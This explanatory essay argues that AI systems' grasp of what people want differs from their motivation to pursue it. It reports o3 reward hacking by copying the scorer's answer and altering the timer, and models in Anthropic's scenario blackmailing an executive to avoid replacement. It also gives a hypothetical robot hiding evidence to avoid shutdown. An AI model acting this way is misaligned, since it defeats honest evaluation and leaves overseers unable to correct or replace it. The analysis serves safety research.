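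Barnett also offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people. Strimling's results on everyday norms mostly support him, though the models made large errors on particular cases.

Soares said he recalled people arguing that an AI would of course work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky replied that getting complicated content into a system's goals is a different task from getting it into its predictions, and that progress on prediction leaves most of the difficulty unsolved. Bensinger asked what problem the new function solved, since a machine could already have consulted a person. But he conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good with language so early.

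Bensinger's question has a practical answer, because a model can rate a million proposed actions in a day and a person cannot. The more serious difficulty arises when a powerful system searches for plans that the rating function scores highly. Suppose the function is right about 9,999 plans in 10,000 but gives the highest possible score to the remaining one, which is disastrous. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers a million will find about 100 of them and choose one over all the sound plans. A rating function can therefore match a person's judgement in everyday use and still be unsafe as the target of a very thorough search.

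Much of the argument was about what MIRI had claimed years earlier. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky denied having said that superintelligences would fail to understand values, a claim Barnett had not attributed to him. One reviewer of Barnett's post found the question extremely important but thought the discussion had failed to make progress. Barnett later regretted his wording and restated his main point more simply. He said that people around 2015 often imagined an AI that would pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

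That fairly describes the typical case, and it is good news about specifying goals. It doesn't show how models behave when what the user wants conflicts with something else training has reinforced.

### Rules that models could state and still broke

The best evidence here comes from tests in which a model showed that it knew what people wanted. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gamed its tests, a behaviour called reward hacking. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 searched for the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared very fast.

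METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of its runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see how the research tasks were scored, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no every time.

Those answers do not prove that o3 had the user's wishes in mind while it cheated, because a model can state a fact and still fail to use it, as happened on SimpleToM. The cheating itself is stronger evidence, because o3 had to look for the scoring software's answer and alter the timing, which someone who had merely overlooked a requirement wouldn't usually do.

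An experiment that Anthropic published in the same month provides stronger evidence, because some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it. Each model managed email for a fictional company and read that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek R1 in 79%.

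Anthropic also ran a version in which nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans did not conflict with the model's assigned goal. Blackmail almost disappeared. The models' knowledge of ethics was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

These rates don't estimate how often models would blackmail someone in a real workplace. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, and the models may have treated it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. These models are all more than a year old, but Claude Fable 5.1's made-up approval shows that models still knowingly violated norms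 in 2026, though apparently rarely.

The car wash mistake looks different because a model that recommends walking gives its reasons openly, gains nothing from the error, and usually corrects itself when somebody mentions the car. Some cases fall in between. In the SaliTrap study, a model that pointed out that a task was impossible but planned it anyway may simply have been trying to oblige the user.

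### Understanding and motivation

Motivation here means whatever determines which outcome a system works towards, and the term does not imply that the system has feelings. A system's motivation can be good or bad whether or not it understands what people want.

| | Works towards what people want | Works towards something else |
|---|---|---|
| Understands what people want | An assistant removes internal comments about pricing before it forwards emails to a supplier | o3 takes the answer from the scoring software and, when asked, says that users would not want this |
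| Does not understand | A chatbot tries to help and sends its user to the car wash on foot | A robot with a reward only for moving a box breaks a vase, having learned nothing about vases |

Better common sense helps most with systems like the chatbot, which already work towards what people want. It would prevent the walk to the car wash and many of the accidents that agents cause when users leave something unsaid. A system also can't reliably respect a norm it can't recognise. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of Mitchell's column quotes her as calling a grasp of humanlike concepts "an essential first step" towards teaching machines ethical concepts.

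Common sense does much less to prevent knowing violations. Suppose a company's agents cause 90 accidents a year through misunderstanding and knowingly break ten rules. If better common sense prevents nine in ten of the accidents, the total falls from 100 to 19, but ten of those 19 are knowing violations, which come from motivation. The remedies for these are to change what training rewards and to set limits that the system cannot override.

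The robot with the vase shows how understanding could make matters worse. If it learns why people value vases but is still rewarded only for moving the box, it has no new reason to go around the vase, but it now has a reason to hide the pieces if it expects that anyone who found them would switch it off before it finished. The blackmail experiment shows that this concern applies to language models too. To make the threat, a model had to infer that the executive wanted to keep his affair secret and would give something up to do so. This kind of inference is folk psychology, which is half of what Choi means by common sense.

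People disagree about how dangerous a capable system with the wrong goals would be. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts that such systems would seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because they could gain more from cooperation than from force. That prediction depends on institutions being strong enough to make cooperation the better option, and on trade being able to serve the systems' goals. For example, a machine that wanted all the matter on Earth for paperclips would eventually have no reason to trade.

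The same knowledge can help people correct a system's motivation. A model that understands what users want can review another model's work and notice that a program appears fast only because the other model altered the timer. Developers can then withhold the reward for that run. This works only if the reviewing model reports what it notices, so it needs the right motivation too.
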